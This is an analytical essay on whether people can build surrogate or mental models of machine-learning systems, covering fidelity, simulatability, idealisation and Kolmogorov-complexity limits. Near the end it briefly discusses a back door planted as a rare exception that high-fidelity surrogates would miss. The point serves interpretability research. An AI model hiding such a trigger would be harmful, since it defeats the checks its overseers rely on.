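# Surrogate models and interpretability: can people build an internal model of how a system behaves?

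## What a surrogate model is, and how it differs from a mental model

A surrogate model is a simpler model used in place of a complicated system to predict what that system will do. Engineers build surrogates to save time. Simulating the airflow around one candidate wing can take hours or days, so a design team runs the full simulation on a limited number of shapes, fits a simple formula to the results and uses it to estimate the results for other shapes. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how people can understand machine-learning systems, can already run a trained system easily, but they want surrogates to help them understand how it behaves. On one view, a system is interpretable exactly to the extent that a person can build a surrogate of it and hold that surrogate in their head.

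The system that a surrogate imitates is called the target system. A mental model is a surrogate that a person holds in their head. Where the surrogate is held matters in practice because nobody can copy a mental model out of its owner's head, run it on new cases and count its errors, as anyone can with a program or a printed list.

### A spam filter and two rules

Suppose a company runs a spam filter that weighs thousands of features of each incoming message and blocks the message or lets it through. The mail administrator cannot follow that calculation. She watches the results for some weeks and writes down two rules: the filter blocks any message that contains a link and comes from an unknown address, and it blocks any message with a program attached. She assumes everything else gets through. She then applies her rules to 100 messages and gets the same result as the filter for 92 of them.

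The filter is the target system and the two rules are the surrogate. The 92 percent is the surrogate's fidelity, or how closely its outputs match the target's on a stated set of inputs.

A surrogate's fidelity is how often it agrees with the model, while its accuracy is how often it is correct. Suppose someone sorts the same 100 messages by hand and finds that the filter classified 90 of them correctly. The rules disagree with the filter on eight messages, and since there are only two possible verdicts, either the rules or the filter must be right each time. The rules therefore classify 82 messages correctly if the filter is right on all eight, and 98 if it is wrong on all eight. Their fidelity is 92% in both cases, even though in the second they are much more accurate than the filter. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would classify 90 correctly, because it would repeat all the filter's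 mistakes.

The 92 also depends on which messages the administrator counted. If 70 of them were internal mail, which the filter and the rules both always let through, then all eight disagreements were among the other 30 messages, and the fidelity on those is 22 out of 30, or 73 percent. If the filter blocked 20 of the 100, a rule that never blocks anything would have agreed with it 80 times, so 92 is less impressive than it looks. Researchers have several formal measures of fidelity, and all of them depend on the choice of inputs. A spammer who studies the filter and changes his messages can make last month's figure useless.

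The administrator meant her rules to hold for all mail, which makes them a global surrogate. A local surrogate is meant to hold only near a single input. For example, "The filter blocked this message because of the link, and would have let it through without one" may be true of one message and its close variants but false of most others. Both kinds are usually post-hoc explanations, which means that someone produces them after the system is trained, using a separate procedure. If the company had programmed the two rules as its filter, the rules would be the system itself, and the question of fidelity would not arise.

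### Software, paper and the head

A surrogate can be software, such as a small classifier that an engineer trains to copy the filter's verdicts. It can process a million messages overnight, so its fidelity is easy to measure, but it may still be too large for anyone to read. A surrogate can also be on paper, like the two rules, a chart or a short decision tree, which a reader has to apply. Or it can be in someone's head, and they apply it from memory.

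In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik described all of these in the same way. He argued that a person who predicts something translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to new ones, and translates the result back into a claim about the world. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, goes through the same stages. It combines oscillations of various frequencies into one that closely follows the level of the tide at a given place. The machine looks nothing like a tide, but it only has to work in the same way "in the aspects under consideration at any moment". Craik hypothesized that the brain too carries a "small-scale model" of the world, on which a person can test a bridge before a train crosses it. He saw no logical difference between a model and the thing modelled, except that the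 model is cheaper, quicker or more convenient to run. He also expected every working model to fail somewhere, since it is a different thing from what it imitates.

Craik's phrase doesn't specify who decides which aspects are under consideration. Marvin Minsky included that person in his definition in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965). He wrote that one thing is a model of another only for a particular observer, and only to the extent that it helps answer that observer's questions about the other. Minsky thought that leaving out the observer leads to circular definitions or to vague talk of "essential features". The two rules are a good model of the filter for a colleague who wonders whether a new supplier's message will arrive, but they are hardly a model at all for an engineer who needs to know which of the filter's weights to change. The choice of messages in the fidelity test therefore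 matters because it determines whose questions the test represents.

Minsky also explained why a mental model is hard to examine directly. He did not expect a person (or an intelligent machine) to have one region that holds the knowledge and another that merely encodes questions and decodes answers, because some of the knowledge goes into the encoding. An investigator therefore has to infer a mental model from the answers its owner gives.

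Twenty years later, in *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, Carroll and Olson (1987) used "surrogate" more strictly, to mean a perfect mimic that always gives the target's answer but need not reach it by the same process. A user with a surrogate could choose the right action in a new situation without being able to explain why it worked. In their usage, a mental model includes what the system contains, how it works and why, and the user can "run" it on trial inputs before acting. It can also be wrong. For example, the idea that a text editor is a typewriter is easy to learn and explains much of what happens on the screen, but it misleads people about the backspace and return keys. Carroll and Olson cited Young's 1983 remark that an adequate surrogate is very difficult to construct even for a pocket calculator, and they doubted whether people ever hold one.

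The administrator's rules better fit the engineers' looser sense of "surrogate", which allows occasional errors. In that sense, a mental model is one kind of surrogate. But the stricter usage brings out a limit of fidelity scores, which is that someone could predict all 100 verdicts and have no idea why the filter blocks anything.

### Two places where the chain can break

A written explanation is usually meant to give the reader a mental model of the system, and errors can enter at two steps. The written rules may not match the filter, as happens with eight messages. The reader may also learn the rules incorrectly. For example, he may forget the rule about attachments, or apply the rule about links even when he knows the sender.

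Knowing how often the rules match the filter and how often a person follows the rules is not enough to tell how often the person matches the filter. The rules match the filter on 92 of the 100 messages. Suppose a new colleague studies the sheet, puts it away, and gives the rules' verdict on 85. If none of his 15 mistakes falls on the eight messages where the rules are wrong, he agrees with the filter on 77. If he makes mistakes on all eight, he gives the filter's verdict by accident each time and agrees with it on 93. Only a direct comparison of his predictions with the filter's verdicts will show how often he agrees with it. A colleague who learned the rules perfectly would understand the surrogate, but he would agree with the filter on exactly 92 messages, and nothing on the sheet would tell him which eight he had wrong.

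The cognitive scientist Donald Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), described much the same chain in symbols. He wrote *t* for the target system, *C(t)* for the conceptual model that a teacher, designer or scientist devises to represent it accurately, and *M(t)* for the mental model that a user has. He added *C(M(t))* for the researcher's conception of the user's mental model, which is a model of a model. Ideally *M(t)* would follow *C(t)* closely, but Norman found that it too often does not.

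Norman's evidence came largely from watching people use machines. In the calculator studies, he asked experienced users to think aloud while they solved arithmetic problems, and questioned them afterwards. They pressed the CLEAR key several times before each new problem on every type of calculator, although only the simplest type needed clearing at all. Similar doubt made one person reluctant to clear the display in the middle of a problem, for fear of erasing the stored numbers too. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people forget the details of a device and confuse it with similar ones, and that their ability to run their models is severely limited. People also keep up habits they call superstitious, because an extra key press takes less effort than working out whether it is necessary.

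These are one observer's impressions, not measured rates, but others came to similar conclusions. *Mental Models Concepts* quotes the systems theorist Jay Forrester, who wrote in 1971 that a mental model is fuzzy and incomplete and can change during a single conversation. If the administrator keeps her two rules in her head instead of on a sheet, there may be no fixed surrogate to test.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

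Norman's subjects did finish their problems, though, and people cite a theorem to argue that anyone who handles a system successfully must have a decent model of it, however well or badly they describe it. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator whose actions *R*, together with the states *S* of the system it regulates, determine an outcome *Z*. They counted regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measured this variation by entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when one outcome always occurs and grows as the outcomes spread out.

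To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from the less common outcome to the more common one would make the distribution less even and lower its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them without raising the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator is then a function from the system's states to the regulator's actions, and in this sense it is a "model" of the system.

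This is much less than the title promises. Conant and Ashby conceded that other regulators can do equally well without being models, though they called them unnecessarily complex. A larger problem is that the theorem uses "model" in a very weak sense. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and it counts as a model because its angle is a constant function of the hole's position, even though it models nothing. Yet Thobani finds that psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists cite the theorem as proof that a brain or a robot needs an internal model of its surroundings. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the claim "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's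 variables and structure from information about them.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, proved a more general result: whenever an agent regulates successfully, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as sensory input arrives. However, the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend as much on how the observer describes the agent as on the agent itself, so the observer matters here as it does in Minsky's definition.

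None of this shows that a person who uses a system successfully has a good mental model of it. Like Thobani's fixed putter, the habit of pressing CLEAR before every problem on every calculator works whether or not the person knows what the key does. An office worker who looks through the junk folder every evening will never lose an important message, but may know nothing about the filter.

### Asking for predictions

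For that reason, researchers who want to know whether someone has a surrogate of a system ask for predictions. Simulatability is how well a person can predict or reproduce the target's outputs. In a forward simulation test, the participant sees an input, such as a message, and predicts the output, such as whether the filter will block it. Carroll and Olson describe a similar test from 1981, in which Mayer and Bayman asked students who were used to calculators what various sequences of key presses would produce. Some students expected the calculator to evaluate as soon as they pressed a number key, others after an operation key such as plus, and others only after the equals key.

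In a counterfactual simulation test, the participant sees an input and its output, then predicts the output for a changed input. For example, the participant might see that the filter blocked a message from an unknown address that contained a link, and then predict whether it would have blocked the same message without the link. In a forward test on the administrator's messages, someone who has noticed only that most mail gets through can score 80 out of 100 by predicting that every message will get through. The same strategy will do much worse in a counterfactual test that includes enough changes that alter the filter's decision and enough that don't.

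## The argument that being interpretable means being open to a surrogate

A prediction test measures interpretability only if predicting a system has something to do with understanding it. One argument ties the two together very tightly:

1. To understand a system is to be able to answer questions about what it would do.
2. Anyone who answers those questions without running the system must get the answers from a surrogate.
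3. A system is interpretable to the extent that people can easily come to understand it.
4. Therefore, a system is interpretable to the extent that people can easily build a faithful surrogate of it.

The phrase "would do" covers cases that have not come up yet. A mail administrator who can only recall which messages her spam filter blocked last week hardly understands the filter. She could find out what it would do with a new message by sending the message through it, so the argument excludes running the system. A trial run covers only one case at a time, and for some systems, such as one that sets the dose on a drug pump, people want to know what the system would do before it does anything. Without a trial run, predicting the system's behavior requires a surrogate almost by definition, because a rule sheet, a small program and a picture in the head all count as surrogates in the loose sense.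 The first premise is therefore the most open to attack.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (2016), defined interpretability much as the conclusion does. Their paper summarises complex data by showing users typical examples together with "criticism", meaning examples that the typical ones represent badly, to help users form better mental models. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) reports their definition as the degree to which a human can consistently predict a model's result, while *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) reports it as a user's ability to predict the results "correctly and efficiently". Efficiency matters to the argument because someone who needs a week to work out how the filter will classify one message may get it right, but nobody would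 say that they find the filter easy to interpret.

*New Perspective of Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives a version of this argument based on changes in a model's output. Analysts often vary one input and plot the output because they cannot tell in advance how it will respond. The paper therefore defines a model's "human predictability" as how easily a person can predict the change in the output. Counterfactual simulation tests measure this ability directly. Linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results, do well by this standard. Räz explains in *ML interpretability* (2024) that the same change in an input of a linear model always produces the same change in the output. If the spam filter were linear, someone who had seen how much a link adds to one message's spam score would know how much it adds to any other message's score.

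### Working through the calculation by hand

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Lipton describes a stricter kind of simulatability, which concerns the calculation as well as its result. In the strictest sense, he writes, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Given an input and the model's parameters (the numbers set in training), they should be able to work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton distinguishes this from decomposability, which requires each part of the model to have an intuitive meaning, and from transparency about the training procedure. He doesn't count post-hoc explanations as transparency, though he thinks they can be useful.

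He also notes that a model can be large and still quick to apply. A full decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions contains 1,023 questions, but each prediction uses only ten of them. A reader could trace any single message through the tree in a minute or two without understanding the whole tree. A "reasonable" time is subjective, though Lipton thinks the limits of human ability keep disagreement about it within several orders of magnitude. No type of model passes automatically, since a linear formula with thousands of terms or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to work through than a compact neural network.

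The spam filter fails this test because nobody can work through thousands of features by hand. Yet the administrator predicts its output correctly 92 times out of 100. So a person can have a good surrogate of a system they cannot simulate in Lipton's sense.

Matthew Barnett, in the post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, objected that requiring step-by-step simulation excludes any system that is better than people at its task. His example is Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure for choosing moves in games. The program plays out many possible continuations, partly at random, counts how often each first move leads to a win, and explores the promising moves more often. A programmer can explain the idea in a few minutes. But if a person could step through those calculations at the board in a reasonable time, they would play as well as the program. So a program that plays better than any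 human is not simulatable, even if its design is simple.

Barnett therefore split the concept in two. Decision simulatability means that a person can step through the procedure and arrive at the same output for any input. Theory simulatability means that they could do it "given enough empty scratch paper and time". He proposed a test for the weaker property. A person studies the algorithm for a few hours, then loses access to all the material and has to operate the algorithm with a pen and a blank sheet of paper. Nobody can memorise a large set of weights in a few hours, so anyone who passes must have found out how the system makes its decisions. Tree search passes and an ordinary neural network fails. (Many of the strongest game programs now combine the two, using a network to judge positions during the search, and would pass only in part.)

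The test allows for systems that outperform people, but what a person learns from those hours of study may not help them predict anything. A program might play out 10,000 continuations of 50 moves each before it chooses a move. A person working through them on paper at ten seconds a move would need 58 days without a break, and might still arrive at a different choice because the continuations are partly random.

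Even a printout of the finished search would not let a reader predict what the program will do later because, as Mern and colleagues point out, the search tree includes moves the program tried while its search strategy was still changing. Their method starts from the finished policy, the rule that assigns an action to each situation. It simulates the policy many times from the current situation and groups the results into a small tree of likely future actions, with a probability for each. An analyst who has to approve the next action can see from this tree what is likely to happen without knowing how the policy works.

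Barnett considered several ways of getting systems that pass his test. Developers could use only algorithms they already understand, which limits what the systems can do, or train small interpretable models to approximate large ones. They could also try to extract readable pseudocode from a network, which he expected to be very hard in general. He wrote most about a compromise called tree regularisation, in which training penalises a network for behaviour that a small decision tree cannot imitate. He conceded that such a tree gives only a rough idea of why the network made a decision. He added that, for safety, people ultimately care less about why a system made a particular decision than about whether it is running any "bad cognitive policies". A person who can predict the system's next output may be unable to tell whether it is running such policies, because that depends on everything the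 system might do.

### Prediction without understanding

A table of the filter's output for every possible message would be a surrogate in Carroll and Olson's strict sense, but it would not explain the filter's behavior.

Part of the reply is that nobody could build the table. Barbiero and colleagues calculate that a table for a system that classifies black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels would need 2^100 rows, or about 1.3 × 10^30. They wrongly say this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10^80. The number is still large enough for the argument, because filling in the table at a billion rows per second would take about 40 trillion years. The conclusion is also about how *easily* people can build a surrogate. This already favours compact ones, because one line that covers a million messages is easier to write and remember than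 a million lines.

For small systems this reply doesn't work. A customer who memorises what each of the twelve buttons on a vending machine delivers can predict the machine perfectly without knowing anything about its mechanism. A defender of the argument can answer that the customer understands everything about the machine that a customer has reason to ask. But a mechanic also asks what the machine would do with a jammed coil or a replacement motor, and nobody can work that out from the list of buttons. The defender can keep the first premise by counting such questions as questions about "what it would do". But people can use a surrogate to answer them only if it has parts that correspond to parts of the machine, and predicting outputs correctly doesn't show that it has any.

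Räz makes a more modest claim, that knowing what a model predicts is arguably necessary for understanding it but isn't sufficient. It is necessary because nobody can explain why a model behaves as it does without some idea of how it behaves. To show what else understanding requires, he draws on philosophers of science for tests of whether someone has grasped a model. One is whether the person can reason about it, manipulate it and work out what would happen if things were different. Another is whether they can foresee its qualitative consequences without calculating. Someone who has only the table of verdicts can look up two messages and compare them, but can't say roughly what happens as messages get longer.

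A correct prediction can also give people very little information. Someone watching a strong chess engine play a beginner can correctly predict every time that the engine will win, without predicting any of its moves. Their fidelity is perfect on the result but may be close to zero on the moves.

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways people predict what a system will do, using a chess-playing computer as his main example. From the physical stance, they work from the system's physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, they assume it will work as its designers intended. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

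On this account, beliefs and goals work as a very compact surrogate. "It wants to win and it knows the rules" takes a moment to learn and applies to every position and every chess engine. It can be so short because it leaves the person using it to figure out what a rational player would do. When only one move avoids checkmate, the person can easily predict the exact move. In a complicated position, a person who plays less well than the engine can't find the best move and can predict only that the engine will win. Barnett found the same limit in step-by-step simulation.

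Dennett also gave a reason to think that the compact surrogate contains something the perfect table lacks. In *True Believers* (1981), he imagined Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he telephones an order for shares. If they don't see that many other movements would have placed the same order, Dennett argued, they have missed a real pattern. He also held that anything people can reliably predict by treating it as having beliefs and desires really does have beliefs, whatever its mechanism. That won't satisfy an engineer who wants to know whether some part of a program represents a goal, because this method of prediction, the intentional stance, works equally well whether or not any part does.

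### Whether a separate model explains only itself

Suppose the administrator tells a supplier that the filter blocked his message because it contained a link and came from an unknown address. Her rule gives the correct verdict, but the filter weighed thousands of features and may have blocked the message mainly because of odd formatting. If so, she has explained her own rule rather than how the filter made its decision.

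Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on explanations of this kind in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare. She thinks trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm, and that developers should instead design models that are interpretable from the start. If the filter consisted of the two rules, what the administrator told the supplier would be true. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, notes that Rudin holds that interpretable models are often about as accurate as black boxes, while many developers see a significant advantage for neural networks in tasks such as translation and image recognition.

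Fleisher calls the complaint the rationalization objection and restates it as an argument. The argument is that a surrogate computes a different function from its target and sometimes gives different outputs. A model with both defects probably can't provide a significant degree of understanding, so surrogates don't provide it. Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both defects, and adds that a simple surrogate with neither would make the complicated target unnecessary. But he rejects the inference from these defects to a lack of significant understanding, because successful scientific models have the same defects.

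One of his examples is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, where R is a constant. The law's model treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract each other. No real molecules are like this, and the van der Waals equation, which adds terms to correct for it, is more accurate over a wider range. Students who learn the simpler law still come to understand something about gases. Another example is vampire bats, which feed regurgitated blood to bats that have failed to find a meal. Biologists use a repeated game, in which each player does best in the long run by returning favours, to explain how this could evolve. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which is far from true of bats, but the false assumptions remove other influences and make the effect of returned favours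 visible.

Fleisher argues that LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a widely used way of building local surrogates, idealises in the same way. To explain one output, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the target on them and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula is simple enough to read. It gives many features a weight of zero. This is false of the target, but it indicates that small changes to those features make no important difference. LIME also concentrates on changes a person could plausibly make, such as a slightly higher income on a loan application. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures.

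The comparison with physics is weakest on the question of when a model fails. Physicists know under which conditions the ideal gas law fails, but a LIME formula by itself doesn't show how far from the original input it holds. Fleisher concedes that many current explanations are poorly supported, and that LIME and a rival method, SHAP, often pick out different features as the most important for the same output. He claims only that surrogates face no objection in principle, and that researchers should judge them as they judge other scientific models, by how well they predict and explain. Machine-learning researchers can do this more easily than people who study bat evolution, because they can run the target on as many new inputs as they like, so they have less excuse for trusting an unchecked surrogate.

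Fleisher also writes that if a bank tells an applicant it refused the loan because his income was too low, it had better be true that low income drove the decision. This condition limits his reply, because a surrogate that is right about most applicants may still be wrong about this one. Rudin's objection is therefore still strong where a person has a right to the reason for a particular decision, while Fleisher's reply is more convincing for someone who wants to know how the system behaves in general.

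Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, borrow from constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory must agree with all the available observations but need not be true about what nobody can observe. They make no claim about the target's real reasons. By their standard, a surrogate must match the target on every recorded input, and whoever maintains it must revise it when it fails on a new one. The administrator would have to add rules to her sheet until it matched the filter's verdicts on all 100 messages. A list of the 100 verdicts would match too, so agreement can't be the only requirement. Müller and colleagues also want a surrogate whose steps a person can trace, and they prefer compact ones. They promise nothing about untried inputs, which are the ones the argument's first premise is about.

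Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, defends even simpler surrogates for people without technical training. Scientists often learn from toy models, such as the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, that are too simple to describe any real case accurately. Páez thinks a doctor or judge who has to use an opaque system can learn about it in a similar way from a short list of rules or a small decision tree, provided its features are meaningful to them. He prefers such global surrogates to local ones like LIME's, because a very small change in the input can produce a completely different local explanation. But he notes that in science the toy model and the full-scale model are both about something in the world, while a toy surrogate is about another model, which usually captures only correlations. A doctor can use a small tree that copies a diabetes predictor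 to learn how the predictor behaves, but she may learn nothing about what causes diabetes.

Páez bases the value of a toy surrogate on what it helps people do rather than on resemblance, since it works so differently from its target. In his view, people understand the target to the extent that they can use it, manipulate it and draw inferences about it with the surrogate's help. How well they do this depends on who they are and what they want. A decision tree can grow too large to be a toy, and Páez leaves it to user studies to find out when that happens.

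### Definitions that include the observer

If the value of a surrogate depends on its user, so does the interpretability of the target. Colombini, Bonchi and colleagues (2025) build this into their definition of explanation in *Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models*. System B explains system A to an observer if the observer perceives B as close to A and less complex than A. The requirement of lower complexity rules out an exact copy of A, which would be no simpler, and a complete table of A's outputs, which most observers would find harder to work with than A itself.

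The mathematical version defines an observer by the translations they accept between different kinds of data, such as from pixels to words, and by a positive number for each building block of a model, which represents the strain the observer feels in dealing with it. These numbers are arbitrary, so a statistician may give a linear formula a low number and a child may give it a high one. To measure how close a surrogate is to its target, Colombini and colleagues run the target on an input, then translate the same input, run the surrogate on it and translate the answer back. The distance between the two systems grows with the gap between the results. This is safer than relying on the observer's impression, since people can easily believe that a poor surrogate is close to its target.

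Barbiero and colleagues use a similar comparison, which they call inference equivariance, to define interpretability itself. In a simplified version of their example, a system receives coloured pictures of the digits 0 and 1. It computes an output Y from two numbers, X1 and X2. A user has worked out that X1 = 1 means "the digit is a one", X2 = 1 means "it is red" and Y = 1 means "the number is even". Given the input (0, 0), the user can proceed in two ways:

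- Run the system, which gives Y = 1, and then translate the output. The number is even.
- Translate the input first, which gives "not a one, not red", and then reason from there. The digit must be a zero, so the number is even.

The system is interpretable for a user if, for every possible input, translating the system's output gives the same answer as translating the input and having the user reason from it. If m is the system, h the user's reasoning and τ the translation, the condition is τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every x. Mathematicians call this property equivariance.

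In the spam example, h is the administrator's two rules, and τ turns the filter's numerical features into terms such as "contains a link". The routes agree on 92 of the 100 messages. Barbiero and colleagues regard a system as partially interpretable when the routes agree on only some inputs, so interpretability comes in degrees. A natural measure is the fidelity of the user's mental model, once the user has translated the inputs and outputs into their own terms.

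Barbiero and colleagues accept that every function is interpretable in principle, because some choice of h and τ will always make the routes agree. This could make the definition as empty as the good regulator theorem. For instance, τ could translate every message the filter blocks as "bad" and every other message as "fine". The administrator would then need only the rule that bad messages get blocked, and she would never be wrong, but someone would have to run the filter on each message to produce the translation. Barbiero and colleagues therefore require a sound translation, in which a term covers the same objects before and after. "Red" may become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum", which means "one". This requirement excludes the translation in the filter example as long as "bad" already has a meaning for the administrator, because the messages she considers bad are not exactly the ones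 the filter blocks.

Another difficulty is that nobody can check every input, as the number of ten-by-ten images shows. Fewer checks are needed if the output depends on only a few properties. If the filter's verdict depended only on whether a message contained a link, came from an unknown address or had a program attached, eight test messages, one for each combination, would show how it treats all mail. Barbiero and colleagues prove that a check shorter than the full table is possible exactly when such a reduced set of properties exists and the translation is sound. A filter that weighs thousands of features may not have such a set.

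Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, replace the user's reasoning with an explicit mental model. They assume that each user can reason with certain kinds of model, such as linear ones. The condition is now that some model of those kinds matches the system's outputs after translation. This is close to a mathematical statement of the claim that a person can hold a surrogate of the system. But it only requires that a suitable surrogate exist, even though the person may never find it, whereas the original argument was about how easily people can build one.

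In their 2026 paper, Barbiero and colleagues also conclude that the ability to predict a model's output is "essential (but not enough)", partly because users who predict correctly may still not understand what happens inside. They add that the model should discard information irrelevant to the task, that its variables should mean what they mean to the user, and that it should belong to a class of models the user can reason about. They say LIME fails the first of these requirements because it uses all the original input features and so does not shorten the check. They hypothesize that these requirements are sufficient. They also take as given which kinds of model a user can reason about, though only experiments with people could establish this.

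### The version that survives

Predicting a system is not always the same as understanding it. The customer at the vending machine can predict what it will do without knowing how it works, and the student of tree search understands the program but can't predict its next move. Neither case is a counterexample if we limit the argument to a particular person and a particular set of questions. The customer can answer questions about the buttons but not the motors. The student can explain how the program would play if it searched half as many continuations, but not which move it will play now.

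In its defensible form, the argument is that a system is interpretable to a particular person, for a particular set of questions, to the extent that the person can obtain and use, with little effort, a surrogate that answers those questions correctly. One can make this exact by describing the questions as a probability distribution over queries and measuring how often the surrogate answers correctly. Under this definition, a claim such as "decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks" is incomplete until someone specifies who will use them and for what purpose.

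An answer is correct if it agrees with the target, whatever the person believes about it. For questions about outputs, anyone who can run the target can check this. The answer to the supplier's question of why the filter blocked his message, however, depends on what happened inside the filter. A surrogate fitted only to the outputs may get every verdict right and still give the wrong reason, so Rudin's objection still applies to questions of that kind.

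The argument does not cover questions about the world. In Lipton's example, a linear model predicts a person's risk of flu. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A doctor who knows all the weights can predict the model's output for any patient but may still draw the wrong conclusion about whether the vaccine works. Räz replies that this is a problem with using a model to understand the world, and that the doctor may understand the model itself perfectly well.

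## What can be proved about simple surrogates

A surrogate that a person can hold in their head has to be small, but many of the systems people want to understand are enormous. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) use this mismatch in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* to criticise mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's internals what algorithm it runs. They argue that any brief summary of a very large model loses its rare cases. A terabyte of weights would fill about 300 million pages of text, so a one-page summary seems bound to leave out almost everything.

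The size of a network's file is a poor guide to how simple its surrogate can be, because a surrogate only has to match what the network does, and a very large network can do something very simple. If a network with a billion weights tells odd numbers from even ones without mistakes, the rule "look at the last digit" is a perfect surrogate for it. A proof needs a measure of how complicated the behaviour is, regardless of how many weights produce it.

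### The shortest program

One such measure is the Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the function's output for every input. The same idea applies to strings. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "01" repeated a million times, which is two million characters long but can be printed by a one-line program. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits.

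Switching programming languages can change K by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That length is fixed, so the choice of language makes little difference for large objects, though it can matter a great deal for small ones. A translator of a few thousand bits is negligible compared with a terabyte, but it is longer than the mail administrator's two rules.

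There is also no general procedure for computing K. Writing a program for a function shows that K is at most the length of that program, but it's usually impossible to show that no shorter one exists. For a large trained network, nobody knows whether K is close to the size of its file or thousands of times smaller.

### What a simpler surrogate must get wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses K to define the best that a simple surrogate can do. Given a budget of k bits, the allowed surrogates are all the functions g with K(g) ≤ k. There are at most 2^(k+1) − 1 of them, because there are no more programs than that. The least error they can reach is

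ε_f(k) = the minimum of E(f, g) over all g with K(g) ≤ k.

E can be the average error over inputs drawn from a stated distribution, or the worst-case error, which is the largest gap between f and g on any input. The smallest achievable error never rises as k grows, because every surrogate allowed at a smaller k is also allowed at a larger one.

According to Rao's complexity gap theorem, any surrogate that is simpler than its target by more than a fixed constant gives a different output from the target on at least one input. This follows almost immediately from the definition of K(f) as the length of the shortest program for f. If a surrogate g gave the same output as the target f on every input, the shortest program for g would also be a program for f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g). The proof doesn't need the constant.

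The theorem does not show how large the error is. Suppose a filter follows the administrator's two rules, except that it lets through one particular message, a link followed by 1,000 random bits, even from an unknown address. Any program that reproduces this filter has to contain those 1,000 bits in some form, so K is about 1,000 bits larger for the filter than for the rules. By the theorem, the rules must disagree with the filter somewhere, but they do so on only one of the 2^1000 messages that consist of a link and 1,000 bits. The administrator could measure a fidelity of 100 percent however much ordinary mail she tested.

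If an attacker planted the exception as a back door, only that message matters. So Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that a summary simpler than the behaviour must lose something. But the theorem gives no reason to think that the loss is large or that it affects cases anyone cares about. Rao derives a lower bound on the worst-case error, equal to the smallest possible distance between a right output and a wrong one. For yes-or-no verdicts, this means only that the summary gets at least one case wrong. For outputs that can be wrong by an arbitrarily small amount, such as a predicted temperature, the bound is zero.

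Rao also claims that the *average* error of a simpler surrogate is always above zero. This is false when some inputs never occur. If nobody ever sends the secret message, the two rules have an average error of zero, although they are 1,000 bits simpler than the filter. In the proof, Rao addresses such cases by replacing the target with a simpler function that agrees with it on every input that occurs. Rao treats the existence of that function as a contradiction, because adding corrections to it would rebuild the target. But the corrections take up bits too (here, 1,000), so there is no contradiction. A surrogate with no average error does need at least as many bits as the simplest function that agrees with the target on every input that occurs.

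That can be far fewer than K(f). Almost all of the 2^100 possible black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels look like noise, and a classifier may treat them in a very complicated way. A surrogate for people who only ever show the classifier digits doesn't have to reproduce its behavior on noise.

One of Rao's results does bound the size of the error. It concerns random functions, which assign yes or no to each n-bit string by coin toss. Rao's counting argument shows that, for nearly all of them, no program shorter than about 18 percent of the full table of 2^n answers can agree with the function on more than three quarters of the inputs. For 20-bit inputs, such agreement would take a program of at least about 189,000 bits, which nobody could memorise. Rao claims that the limit applies to every program even slightly shorter than the full table, but the argument works only up to about 18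 percent, and the claim is false. A program that lists the first three quarters of the answers and outputs "yes" for the rest is right on about seven eighths of the inputs.

Trained systems, however, are not random functions. A random function's outputs on a million inputs don't help predict its output on the next one, whereas a useful spam filter correctly classifies messages it has never seen. Rao suggests only that complex systems may resemble random functions in certain regions of their input space.

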